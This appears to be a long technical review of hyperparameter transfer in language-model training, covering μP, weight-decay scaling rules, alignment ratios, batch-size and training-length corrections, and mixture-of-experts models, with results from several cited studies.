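Copying 2⁻⁶ to the 10-billion-parameter model raises its loss by 0.006 compared with the best learning rate at that size. Going from 600 million to 10 billion parameters, a 16-fold increase, lowers the loss by 0.295, or about 0.074 per doubling. At that rate, using the copied learning rate is like training a model about 6% smaller. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the benefit of each doubling is already shrinking at this size. The difference matters in an expensive run, but it is small next to the cost of a sweep at 10 billion parameters,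 because one extra run doubles the bill.

The drift probably comes at least partly from the weight decay, since Lingle had seen a similar shift in the smaller experiments with the same kind of decay. When Lingle removed weight decay from the 2-million-parameter proxy but kept it in the target, the proxy's best rate was 2⁻⁵, the same as the 10-billion-parameter model's. Lingle calls this method a heuristic. No theory predicts that it will work, and the evidence for it comes from one series of models.

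### What a sweep can detect

A sweep can miss drift in the optimal learning rate that is smaller than the grid spacing. If the loss curve is symmetric, a grid with fourfold steps picks 2⁻⁶ whenever the true optimum is between 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻⁵. The optimum can therefore move by almost a factor of four without changing the selected learning rate, which is why the first grid missed the drift in Lingle's largest experiment.

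A coarse grid can also exaggerate a small shift that crosses the midpoint between two rates. With standard weight decay, Lingle's best tested rate rose fourfold, from 2⁻⁸ at width 128 to 2⁻⁶ at width 512, but the losses at these two rates were close at both widths. Parabolas through the neighboring points suggest that the optimum moved by only about 30%.

Random seeds set a second limit. Near the minimum, the loss is roughly

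L(x) ≈ L_min + a·x²,

where x is the number of doublings between the chosen rate and the best one. For Lingle's 10-billion-parameter model, a is about 0.007. Being wrong by a factor of two costs 0.007, while being wrong by a factor of 1.4 (half a doubling) costs less than 0.002. When Lingle repeated the smaller experiments at width 128, losses near the minimum typically varied between seeds by 0.002 to 0.005. A sweep with one seed per rate therefore can't locate the optimum much more precisely than to within a factor of 1.4.

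Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise between seeds only slowly. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.003, distinguishing two learning rates whose losses differ by 0.001 takes about 70 runs at each rate. That is infeasible for a large model, and such a small difference in loss would hardly justify it.

When the loss curve is flat near the optimum, drift in the best learning rate barely changes the loss, which makes the drift hard to detect. A slightly wrong scaling rule will also pass the test, so the evidence for any particular rule is weaker. Sweeps that extend far from the optimum are more informative because the increase in loss there is large compared with the noise. They also show that the curve is asymmetric. In the table for widths up to 2,048, a learning rate 16 times too low raises the widest model's loss by 0.200, while one 16 times too high raises it by 0.733.

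The direction of drift matters as well as its size. In Lingle's largest experiment, the best learning rate rises with width, so a rate copied from a small model is slightly too low and the larger model trains a little less well than it could. Under standard parametrization (SP), a copied rate is too high and can ruin the run.

### Standard parametrization with separate learning rates

In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SP with a separate learning rate for each type of layer, as in μP. They trained tens of thousands of eight-block transformers at 14 widths from 128 to 16,384, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. Their learning-rate grids were much finer than Lingle's, spaced by factors of 2^0.5 or 2^0.25, and their main experiments used no weight decay.

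For SP, they kept the embeddings' Adam learning rate constant and made the hidden and output rates proportional to 1/n, where n is the width. They tuned the ratios between these three rates at width 1,024 and reused the ratios at every other width.

The best base rate then hardly changed with width. It scaled as n^−0.05 under SP, n^−0.06 under μP, and n^−0.02 under the neural tangent parametrization. With the μP exponent, making a network 128 times wider lowers its best base rate by only about a quarter. Everett and colleagues conclude that hyperparameters can transfer under any of the parametrizations they tested, given suitable rates for each layer. This contradicts the claim in *Tensor Programs V* that only μP allows transfer.

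SP also reached lower losses than μP. The table gives the lowest losses at 26.8 billion parameters, with the base learning rate tuned separately for each entry. In its first column, μP refers only to the initial weights and multipliers.

| | One learning rate for all layers | Separate rates | Separate rates with tuned ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |

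Everett and colleagues use these results to criticize the 2022 GPT-3 comparison, in which the μP model had separate learning rates and several tuned constants, while the SP baseline had neither. The equivalent comparison in the table is between μP's last entry and SP's first, where μP is better by 0.026. When both have separate rates and tuned ratios, SP is better by 0.027. An SP model with 15.3 billion parameters also outperformed the μP model with 26.8 billion.

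Everett and colleagues' learning rates for SP scale with the same powers of the width n as μP's rates for Adam. The remaining difference is the variance of the initial output weights, which is 1/n in SP and 1/n² in μP. Everett and colleagues dropped μP's assumption that training aligns the last hidden activations with the initial output weights. They suspect that the smaller initial weights hurt μP because next-token scores then start close to zero in wide models.

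Lingle had tested the same change at widths up to 2,048. With SP's larger initial output weights and everything else as in μP, the learning rate still transferred, and the lowest loss at width 2,048 was about the same (2.509, compared with 2.511 under μP). However, the larger weights made the widest model less tolerant of high learning rates. At a rate of 2⁻², its loss was 7.471, compared with 3.244 under μP, although this comparison uses only one seed.

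Training length might explain why only one of the studies found an advantage for SP. In their main experiments, Everett and colleagues trained every model on about 6.6 billion tokens, or a quarter of a token per parameter for the largest. Lingle's widest model in this test was trained on about 27 tokens per parameter. A model's starting point could well matter more in a very short run. Everett and colleagues also trained every model for the same number of steps, whereas larger models normally train for longer. Their additional experiments with longer training for larger models suggest that the learning rates then have to fall faster with width.

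The rule that best preserves the learning rate across widths need not give the lowest loss. Another of their experiments used hidden learning rates proportional to 1/√n, which would be right if weight updates were uncorrelated with a layer's inputs. The best base rate fell steeply with width, with exponents between −0.58 and −0.69 for SP, μP and the neural tangent parametrization, so a rate copied from a proxy would have been far too high. But when they retuned the base rate at every width, μP reached a loss of 2.590 at 26.8 billion parameters, slightly lower than the 2.599 it reached with the rule that did transfer.

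### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

A sweep also shows at which learning rates training breaks down. This breakdown is expensive to study directly because it often appears only in large models. *Tensor Programs V* proposed transferring hyperparameters in reverse, from a large model to a small one. The team took a transformer of width 8,192 that had diverged in the middle of training, converted its settings to width 256, and saw the small model diverge too. From the small model's activations, they found that the attention scores had blown up, and they later confirmed the same cause in the large model. The method also reproduced the repeated failures of a 6-billion-parameter SP model in a 100-million-parameter model, where a new search found settings that solved the problem.

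In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced two known failures of large transformers in small models by raising the learning rate. In one, the attention scores keep growing, and in the other, the output logits drift away from the log probabilities they should represent. The remedies engineers had used on large models worked equally well on the small ones.

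These remedies offer an alternative to keeping the best learning rate fixed across widths. Wortsman and colleagues combined several techniques to train small models that reached similar losses over learning rates that differed by orders of magnitude. If loss varies that little with the learning rate, an engineer can copy a rate that is well off the optimum and still get a model that is nearly as good.

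They could also predict some failures by tracking how the sizes of activations and gradients changed as models grew. As Everett and colleagues recount, gradients in SP models shrank with size and approached 10⁻⁸ at 1.2 billion parameters. Adam's constant ε is commonly set to that value, so it was no longer negligible. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.6-billion-parameter model. Everett and colleagues started their own experiments with ε at 10⁻⁹ and found that lowering it further made no difference to SP or μP at any size they tried. It substantially improved the mean-field parametrization, which is closely related to μP but has hidden gradients that shrink faster with width. Only this parametrization's best learning rate had clearly drifted in their sweeps, and lowering ε reduced the drift.

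## Measurements inside networks: weight decay and the assumptions behind the rules

To find out why learning rates transfer, which sweeps can't show, Kosson and colleagues recorded weights, updates and activations while language models trained. They found that μP's central assumption fails early in training, and that independent weight decay keeps narrow and wide networks learning at the same pace for the rest of the run.

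Their models were Llama-style transformers with 20 blocks and widths from 128 to 2,048, the largest with about a billion parameters. They trained every model with AdamW for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each. They kept SP's initialization and took only the layer-wise learning rates from μP, a combination that Everett and colleagues had found to work at least as well as full μP.

### The equation behind the measurements

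Take a layer with weights W, inputs X and outputs Y = WX. An update ΔW changes the outputs by ΔY = ΔW·X. Write ‖M‖ for the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The measurements concern three quantities:

- The relative weight update, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, is the size of one step as a fraction of the weights.
- The relative representation change, ‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖, is how far that step moves the layer's outputs, as a fraction of their size.
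- The alignment ratio is how strongly the update acts on the inputs, ‖ΔW·X‖/(‖ΔW‖‖X‖), divided by how strongly the weights do, ‖WX‖/(‖W‖‖X‖).

It follows from these definitions that

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = alignment ratio × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

The size of an update relative to the weights is more informative than its absolute size because many layers feed into a normalization layer. Doubling the weights of a layer that does so leaves the normalized output unchanged but halves the effect of an update of a given size.

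μP assumes that the alignment ratio grows as √n, where n is the layer's fan-in. Random initial weights act on a typical input with strength 1/√n, while an update that points along the input acts with a strength near one at any width. The ratio would then be about 11 at width 128 and 45 at width 2,048. To keep the relative representation change the same, the wide network's relative weight update has to be a quarter of the narrow one's. Adam's 1/n rule does this at the start of training, because it makes the updates' entries 16 times smaller while the initial weights are only 4 times smaller. (*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes μP as keeping ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ constant across widths. That is true of the spectral norm, but not of the norm used here.)

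In the actual runs, the ratio soon fell to about one at both widths. Halfway through training it was close to one in every layer, although in the first block's attention output matrix the narrow network's ratio settled well below the wide one's. Once the ratio no longer depends on width, the relative weight update shouldn't either. A rule that cuts the wide network's relative update to a quarter therefore makes that network learn too slowly.

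### How weight decay sets the size of the updates

Standard weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, and Adam then adds an update whose entries have a size of about η. If the update is perpendicular to the weights, as random updates nearly are, the squared sizes add. The typical size ρ of a weight therefore changes as

ρ² → (1 − ηλ)²ρ² + η².

Large weights lose more to decay than they gain from updates, and small weights gain more than they lose, so ρ settles at an equilibrium. Setting the two sides equal and ignoring the tiny term in (ηλ)² gives 2ηλρ² = η², or ρ = √(η/2λ). The relative weight update is then

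η/ρ = √(2ηλ).

The formula no longer depends on the initial weights, and it depends on the learning rate only through its product with λ. Real training follows it only roughly, because momentum and correlated gradients violate the assumption that updates are random.

In the experiments, the best setting at width 128 was η = 0.008 with λ = 0.1. The table applies the formula to a 16-fold widening, ignoring the learning-rate schedule.

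| | Width 128 | Width 2,048, standard decay | Width 2,048, independent decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Decay coefficient λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Product ηλ | 0.0008 | 0.00005 | 0.0008 |
| First relative weight update | 9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Relative weight update at equilibrium | 4% | 1% | 4% |

Standard decay keeps the relative update at a quarter of the proxy's throughout training, as μP prescribes. Independent decay starts at a quarter and then returns to the proxy's 4%, as an alignment ratio of one requires. As expected, the measured relative representation change was similar at both widths in almost every layer under independent decay, but very different under standard decay.

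The learning-rate sweeps fit this account too, and they confirm the observations by Lingle and by Blake and colleagues that standard decay breaks transfer.

| Weight decay | Best base rate, width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2,048 | Lowest loss, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 2.801 |
| Standard | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 2.798 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 2.815 |

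Under standard weight decay, the best learning rate transfers poorly across widths, but retuning it at width 2,048 gives a loss as good as independent decay's. The retuned base rate is 0.064, which μP divides by 16 at that width, so the hidden layers train at 0.004. The product ηλ is then 0.0004, within a factor of two of the best product under independent decay. In effect, retuning raised the base rate enough to offset most of μP's reduction.

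In a further experiment, Kosson and colleagues controlled the relative update directly by resetting the weights to their initial size after every step, so that the learning rate alone determined it. μP's assumption implies that the best learning rate should then fall with width n as 1/√n. It roughly did in runs of 100 steps, but it barely changed with width in runs of 1,000 and 20,000. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) also fixed the size of the weights, in four-layer models trained on 10 billion tokens. The best rate changed by a factor of only about 1.4 between widths 128 and 2,048, whereas 1/√n scaling would give a factor of 4.

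*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* studied another architecture, which normalizes its weight vectors at every step and uses no weight decay. It measured partial alignment and found that the learning rate transferred best when the hidden layers' rate fell as n^−3/4. Since the typical weight in these models shrinks as 1/√n, the relative update under that rule falls as n^−1/4, so it halves when width grows 16-fold. μP would quarter it, and an alignment ratio of one would keep it constant. The alignment ratio is therefore not independent of width in every architecture.

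### Why the alignment ratio falls

The derivation of μP uses an update computed from one example. In practice an update averages the contributions of B examples, and in a transformer every token in the batch counts as an example. When an input passes through the layer again, its own contribution to the update produces a correlated sum of size n. Each of the other contributions produces a random sum of size √n, and together they add up to about √(nB). If B is much larger than n, the other examples outweigh the input's own contribution. These runs had about a million tokens per batch and a fan-in of at most 6,144. μP's theory takes the opposite limit, where the width goes to infinity while the batch size stays fixed.

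For a simple model with one unit, Kosson and colleagues found that the strength with which an update acts on its inputs is roughly

√(1/n + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ)),

where φ is a signal-to-noise ratio that measures how much the examples' gradients agree. Early in training they agree a good deal. With φ = 1 and a million tokens, the formula gives 0.71 at both widths, so μP's assumption holds. Later the gradients mostly disagree. With φ = 0, it gives 0.088 at width 128 and 0.022 at width 2,048, the same strengths as for random weights, and the alignment ratio is one. A batch of 16 would restore μP's assumption even at φ = 0, with strengths of 0.27 and 0.25.

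At ηλ = 0.0008, weight decay also shrinks the initial weights to less than 2% of their original size over 5,000 steps, and the rest of the matrix is accumulated updates. If those updates act on the inputs about as strongly as the newest one does, the ratio is again close to one. This part of the explanation is an intuition, since the alignment of trained weights is hard to analyze.

Other studies have measured alignment differently. Everett and colleagues used the total change in the weights since initialization and found only partial alignment. Haas and colleagues considered whether changing alignment explains why SP tolerates higher learning rates than theory predicts, but attributed this tolerance to the stabilizing effect of the loss function instead. Kosson and colleagues suggest that their focus on single updates may explain the different conclusion.

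### Training without weight decay

The alignment ratio also falls to about one without weight decay, so decay is not what breaks the assumption. But the learning rate still transfers better than with standard decay, for a reason that the equation for ρ makes clear. With λ = 0, the weights only grow. After t steps at a constant rate, the relative update is

1/√(ρ₀²/η² + t),

where ρ₀ is the initial size of a weight. Once t is large, the learning rate hardly matters. With the learning rates in the worked example, the first relative updates are 9% at width 128 and 2.3% at width 2,048, but after 10,000 steps they are 1.0% and 0.9%.

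The two widths therefore end up learning at a similar pace by accident. That pace keeps falling as 1/√t whether or not this suits the model, which may be why these runs ended with slightly higher losses. The accidental similarity in pace may help to explain why μP looked sound in experiments without weight decay, such as Lingle's basic sweep.

### μP as a learning-rate warmup

Most recipes for training language models include a warmup, which starts the learning rate low and raises it over the first part of training. Kosson and colleagues argue that μP with independent weight decay works mainly as an additional warmup.

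The network of width 2,048 could be trained with or without μP's scaling. Without it, η is 0.008 and λ is 0.1. With μP and independent decay, η is 0.0005 and λ is 1.6. Both runs have the same ηλ, so both eventually reach a relative update of 4%. But the first relative update is 36% in the unscaled run and 2.3% in the μP run, a factor of 16. By the recurrence for ρ, at a constant learning rate, the μP run's relative updates reach half the size of the other run's after about 440 steps and 90% after about 1,700. The measured updates also started at one-sixteenth of the other run's size and then converged, but faster than the simple model predicts.

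If this early difference is all that μP contributes, an explicit warmup should replace it. The test used several schedules without μP's learning-rate scaling. The 10% and 50% figures are the share of training over which the learning rate rose linearly. The last two schedules multiplied the 10% warmup by a second factor, which started at one-sixteenth for the widest model. This factor grew exponentially over the first half of training in one schedule and followed a formula based on the weight-decay model in the other.

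| Method | Best rate, width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2,048 | Lowest loss, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP, independent decay, 10% warmup | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.792 |
| No μP scaling, 10% warmup | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.785 |
| No μP scaling, 50% warmup | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.808 |
| No μP scaling, extra exponential factor | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.808 |
| No μP scaling, extra factor from decay model | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.800 |

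Both extra factors restored transfer, but the long linear warmup did not, possibly because it rises too fast at first. At step 2,500, the 50% warmup has reached a quarter of its peak and the exponential schedule only an eighth. The exponential schedule's slower start gives the alignment ratio more time to fall.

The test shows that μP's learning-rate scaling was replaceable in these models, but not that warmup is its only benefit everywhere. With an ordinary 10% warmup and no μP scaling, the best learning rate moved by only a factor of two over a 16-fold increase in width, and the widest model reached the lowest loss in the table. However, μP with independent weight decay was still the most stable at high learning rates. The two interventions are also not quite the same, because the explicit warmups applied to every parameter, whereas μP's scaling affects only the hidden and output weights.

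Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, did not need the extra warmup. Learning rates still transferred better with independent decay than with standard decay, but the best rate drifted with width under both. Wider networks reached their lowest training loss at smaller relative changes and their lowest validation loss at larger ones, probably because high learning rates also reduce overfitting.

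*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) makes a similar argument about optimizers that fix the size of the weights. It attributes their distinctive behavior to larger effective learning rates early in training, and reproduces that behavior by changing Muon's learning-rate schedule.

### Competing rules for scaling weight decay

μP's theory offers little help in choosing a decay rule. *μpscaling small models* (2026) points out that *Tensor Programs V* does not explicitly discuss weight decay, although its code includes it. According to Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, the infinite-width analysis makes the same predictions for any λ that grows no faster than width. That covers both standard and independent decay.

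Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, had argued for the independent form on other grounds. They treat the trained weights as a running average of updates over about the last 1/(ηλ) steps. In the worked example, this span is 1,250 steps for both the proxy and the target with independent decay. With standard decay, the target's span would be 20,000 steps, the length of the entire run. They argue that the span should not depend on width, which requires increasing λ in proportion to width as η falls.

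They tested the idea on GPT-style models with widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, trained for 250,000 steps. The best λ rose with width, but once they scaled λ this way, the best base value stayed nearly constant. The same change restored learning-rate transfer in image classifiers. Kosson and colleagues object that the averaging picture ignores how later updates depend on earlier ones. Both explanations lead to the same setting, so a successful sweep isn't evidence for one over the other.

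Fan and colleagues recommend a weaker rule. They try to preserve each layer's gain, the size of its outputs divided by the size of its inputs. They found that, at equilibrium, the largest factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs grow roughly as √(η/λ)·n^0.75. With μP's η proportional to 1/n, this stays constant if λ is proportional to √n. The table shows the effect of each rule when width increases 16-fold, calculated from their formula for the gain and the equilibrium formula for the relative update.

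| Rule | λ at 16 times the width | Relative weight update | Layer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant λ (standard) | 0.1 | × 1/4 | × 2 |
| λ proportional to √n | 0.4 | × 1/2 | × 1 |
| λ proportional to n (independent) | 1.6 | × 1 | × 1/2 |

No rule in the table keeps both quantities fixed. Independent decay changes layer gain but still works in Llama-style models, possibly because normalization layers and trainable gains can compensate for the change.

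The √n rule also held when Fan and colleagues tested it on Llama-style models. The best learning rate and the best decay both stayed in place across widths from 256 to 2,048. They also found that a higher λ with a lower η gives almost the same loss over a wide range, so a sweep may not be sensitive enough to reject either rule. They do not claim that the exponent holds for other architectures, and they kept the number of attention heads fixed, while Kosson and colleagues kept the size of each head fixed.

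The disagreement extends beyond AdamW. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three published rules as they apply to μP with Muon. Wang and Aitchison's rule makes λ inversely proportional to the amount of data. The rule from *Power Lines* (2025), by Bergsma and colleagues, makes λ inversely proportional to the square root of data times model size, and a third rule makes λ inversely proportional to width. These rules conflict with one another and with reports that larger models benefit from more decay. The choice of rule may hardly matter in short runs. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found no significant benefit from any weight decay in runs of 2,000 steps.

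### Accounts that keep μP central

The new measurements don't refute Hayou's proof or Noci and colleagues' sharpness measurements, and both still support μP. But the proof's conclusion can be correct and have little bearing on a run that uses weight decay and has more steps, and more tokens per batch, than a layer has units.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* attributes μP's advantage to one rule, that the embedding learning rate does not shrink with width. In that study, SP's learning rate shrank as 1/n in all layers, which left four differences from μP: the learning rates of the embeddings and the normalization layers, the initial output weights, and the attention scale. Across the 16 possible combinations, only changes to the embedding rate mattered. Giving SP an embedding rate that does not shrink with width made its transfer nearly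 as good as μP's, and lowering μP's embedding rate brought back SP's instabilities.

Both findings can be true, because each study held constant what the other varied. The embedding study kept ηλ independent of width in every comparison, as independent decay does, while Kosson and colleagues froze the embeddings' learning rate across widths. The embedding study also reports that warmup is crucial for observing transfer and that the embeddings' learning rate matters most early in training, which fits the warmup explanation. In its tests, weight decay made losses easier to predict from smaller models, but when training length grew in proportion to model size, it made large models more sensitive to errors in the transferred learning rate.

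### When a rule works for a different reason

μP with independent weight decay is still a valid and practical choice, according to Kosson and colleagues, but their findings change where engineers should expect it to work. By the original argument, transfer should become more reliable as networks widen, and the form of weight decay, the batch size and the length of the run should matter little. If the new account is right, those three factors determine whether transfer works. μP's prescribed cut in relative updates suits a run of 100 steps, but has to fade in a run of 20,000.

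The coordinate check covers only a few training steps, within the brief period when μP's assumptions hold, so a model with standard weight decay can pass the check even if its hyperparameters fail to transfer thousands of steps later. Detecting that failure would require comparing relative representation changes at two or more widths, well into training.

A procedure can work for reasons other than those used to justify it, in which case its past successes are evidence only for conditions like those already tested. Extending it to other conditions requires a correct explanation, and the newer explanation also has limits. It assumes that equal relative changes in representations lead to equal best learning rates, which is a heuristic without guarantees. Almost all the evidence comes from AdamW and from language models of up to a billion parameters. Kosson and colleagues expect quite different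 behavior from optimizers such as Muon, which may keep the alignment of updates low and steady throughout training.

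## Transfer across batch size, training length, optimizers and architectures

A large training run usually uses bigger batches and many more steps than its proxy. It may also use an optimizer, a number format or a type of layer that the original μP rules don't cover. μP's theory takes width to infinity with everything else fixed, so it doesn't predict how these other changes affect the best hyperparameters.

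*Tensor Programs V* claims theoretical support only for transfer across width, but it also reports empirical transfer across depth, batch size, sequence length and training time in transformers. In its sweeps, hyperparameters generally transferred if the smaller run had a batch size of at least about 32, sequences of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. The paper says that dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay are not expected to transfer. Both limit overfitting, and the right amount depends on the amount of data as well as model size, so a rule based only on model size can't determine it.

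The BERT experiment relied on transfer across training time, because the proxy's runs had a tenth as many steps as BERT-large's. The shorter runs cut the compute per trial by a factor of 10, and the smaller model cut it by a further factor of 22. Nobody checked whether the best learning rate was the same for both lengths.

### Batch size

In sweeps at Apple, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate changes with batch size unless a further rule corrects for it. They took this rule from a 2022 analysis of Adam by Malladi and colleagues and extended it to weight decay.

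The gradient of a batch is the true gradient g plus noise from the choice of examples. If the noise has size σ and is much larger than g, Adam's divisor √v is close to σ, and each step moves a weight by about

−η(g/σ + e),

where e is a random number of size one. Over k steps, the steady part adds up to kηg/σ in size and the random part to about η√k.

Now make the batch κ times larger and train on the same number of tokens. There are k/κ steps, and averaging over more examples reduces the noise to σ/√κ. If the learning rate rises to √κ·η, both parts stay the same:

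- steady part: (k/κ) · √κ·η · g/(σ/√κ) = kηg/σ
- random part: √κ·η · √(k/κ) = η√k

Standard weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of the weights per step. To remove the same total in k/κ steps instead of k, λ must rise by a factor of √κ, as η does. Under independent decay, the fraction removed doesn't depend on η, so λ must rise by a factor of κ. Forgetting to adjust λ therefore causes a larger error with independent decay, even though independent decay works better across widths.

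Adam's running averages need a correction too. Each covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, where β is β₁ for the gradient and β₂ for its square. For the averages to cover the same number of tokens, 1 − β must grow in proportion to the batch size. With a typical β₁ of 0.9, a fourfold larger batch requires 0.6, and a tenfold larger one requires zero, which leaves no averaging at all. The rule can't be applied to larger increases. It should fail earlier if the batch is large enough to average away most of the noise, since the derivation assumes that noise dominates.

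Within the range Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested, learning rate and weight decay both transferred with the corrections but not without them.

### Training length

When the same team kept the batch size fixed and trained for κ times as many steps, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√κ. They cite Bjorck and colleagues, who fitted exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size. If 1/√κ also holds for BERT, the rate for BERT-large should have been about a third of the proxy's.

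Their rule for longer training starts by increasing only the batch size. The run keeps the proxy's hyperparameters and number of steps, but each step uses more tokens, so it is less noisy. The best learning rate hardly changed when they tested this. The batch-size rule then converts the settings to whatever batch size the hardware allows. The table shows this conversion, with illustrative settings, for a run with 16 times as many tokens as its proxy.

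| | Proxy | Same batch | 4 times the batch | 16 times the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Learning rate η | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Standard decay λ | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| β₁ | 0.9 | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| β₂ | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.95 |
| Adam's ε, relative to proxy | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Wang and Aitchison argued for holding their averaging span, 1/(ηλ), at a fixed share of training. In every column, it is a quarter of the run.

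The rule for training length has weaker support than the one for batch size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a hypothesis, and they tested it on one dataset with a cosine schedule. They note that the best peak learning rate may follow a different rule if the schedule's shape changes with training length.

Another of their experiments suggests that the best shape for the learning-rate schedule does change with training length. They split the training of a 121-million-parameter model into 16 intervals and tried essentially every way of stepping the learning rate down through five values, a total of 4,842 schedules. For training lengths from 155 million to 1.24 billion tokens, the best schedule for a shorter run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. High rates make faster progress early, but a run needs a low rate at the end to reach a low loss. A short proxy run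 is therefore a poor guide to the learning rates for the first part of a longer run.

### Separate settings for each type of weight

μP already gives embeddings, hidden weights and output weights different learning rates as the width grows, but most engineers start them all from one tuned number. Mlodozeniec and colleagues asked how much they could gain by tuning each part separately on the proxy, and whether the gain would survive transfer.

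They gave each of 13 types of weight its own learning rate, weight decay, initialization scale and Adam settings, and added a multiplier for each layer's depth. For a deeper target, they interpolated the depth multipliers by relative position, so a layer halfway up the target uses the values from halfway up the proxy. The final search covered 79 numbers.

Ordinary random search worked poorly with so many settings. The learning rate at which training fails can differ by orders of magnitude between types of weight, and depends in complicated ways on the other learning rates. Nearly every run diverged when the search limits were wide, and the search missed the optimum when they were narrow. The method that worked drew new trials from a small region around the best settings so far and shrank the region when progress stopped.

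On a 50-million-parameter proxy trained on 1.6 billion tokens, the best shared settings required 2.3 times as much training to match the results of separate settings. Most of the gain came from using different settings for different types of weight. Adding the depth multipliers helped somewhat, and letting every layer's learning rates vary freely gave almost no further improvement.

The gain was smaller after transfer. The paper's main text describes a target with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 26 billion tokens, which reached the same loss 27% faster than it did with transferred shared settings. The captions give a speedup of 1.32 times and, for the benchmark tests, a model with 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens. The target's size affects whether the search was worthwhile. Training the smaller target takes about 420 times as much compute as one proxy run, so the budget of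 5,000 trials would equal about 12 runs of the smaller target, but less than half a run of the larger one.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrinks with scale. The proxy may have been too small. In a separate test on a 483-million-parameter model, a shared learning rate tuned at 58 million parameters raised the loss slightly, while one tuned at 136 million barely raised it.

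### Query-key normalization

A new component can need its own scaling rule even if it has very few weights. Many recent transformers normalize the queries and keys in each attention head and then multiply them by trainable gains. The heads in a layer usually share these gains, and engineers usually widen the model by adding heads.

When attention heads share a normalization gain, the gain's gradient is a sum over heads. Under μP, each term shrinks like 1/n, where n is the width, but the number of terms grows like n, so the sum stays at order one. The gradients of ordinary normalization gains shrink like 1/n. Adam takes steps of the same size in both cases, but its constant ε has to scale with the gradient. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore keep ε constant across widths for the shared gains and scale it as 1/n for the ordinary gains inside the blocks.

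### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many blocks, called experts. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. This lets the model have many more parameters without using much more compute per token. It also has more dimensions that can grow than a dense model does, and μP's rules for dense models cover only the width.

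*μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts* (Małaśnicki, Ciebiera et al., 2025) derives a rule for scaling width with the number of experts fixed. It treats the experts' matrices as hidden weights because both their dimensions grow with width. It treats the router as an output weight because its number of inputs grows with width but its number of outputs is fixed.

Tests of the rule used 16-layer models with eight experts, one of them active per token, at widths up to 2,048. The best learning rate changed a good deal with width under SP but only slightly under the new rule. It changed just as little when μP was applied to the experts but not the router, so the experiment supports the rule's treatment of the experts but can't confirm its treatment of the router.

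*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extended CompleteP to the number and size of experts. Each dimension affects a different sum, as the table shows. The ratio r is an expert's hidden width divided by the model's width.

| What grows | What it affects | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model width n | The sums in the router and in each expert | Adam rates proportional to 1/n |
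| Number of active experts | The sum of the experts' outputs | Divide the sum by the number active |
| Expert size r, relative to width | The sum over an expert's hidden units | Initial size and Adam rate of its second matrix proportional to 1/r |
| Share of experts that are active | The number of tokens each expert sees | None |

The rule makes the second matrix's initial weights shrink faster with r than under SP, which would scale them as 1/√r. μP similarly starts output weights smaller than standard fan-in scaling would.

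Jiang and colleagues keep the share of active experts fixed because it acts like a batch size. If a quarter of the experts are active, each expert trains on about a quarter of the tokens in the batch. If one in 12 is active, each trains on about a twelfth, while the attention layers still train on all of them. No single change to the learning rate suits both the experts and the attention layers, so Jiang and colleagues did not expect transfer between different shares. Their experiments partly confirmed this.

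At a fixed share, the best learning rate and initialization scale both transferred when Jiang and colleagues varied width, depth, number of experts or expert size, one at a time. The models had 51 million to 2 billion total parameters. Each trained on a billion tokens, with warmup for half the run, so the test resembles the early part of a longer run. The team also had to tune fixed multipliers for each group of weights, without which training could become unstable even near the best learning rate.

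Their theory supports these results for a simplified network made only of mixture-of-experts layers and trained with infinitely small gradient steps. As the width, depth and number of experts go to infinity, training approaches a limit that depends on the share of active experts but not on their number. The proof does not cover Adam.

The two studies seem to disagree about granularity, which means splitting each expert into G smaller ones and activating G times as many. Małaśnicki and colleagues found that this broke learning-rate transfer, but their rule did not correct for the number or size of the active experts. Splitting experts this way keeps the share of active experts fixed, so the rules from Jiang and colleagues cover it in principle.

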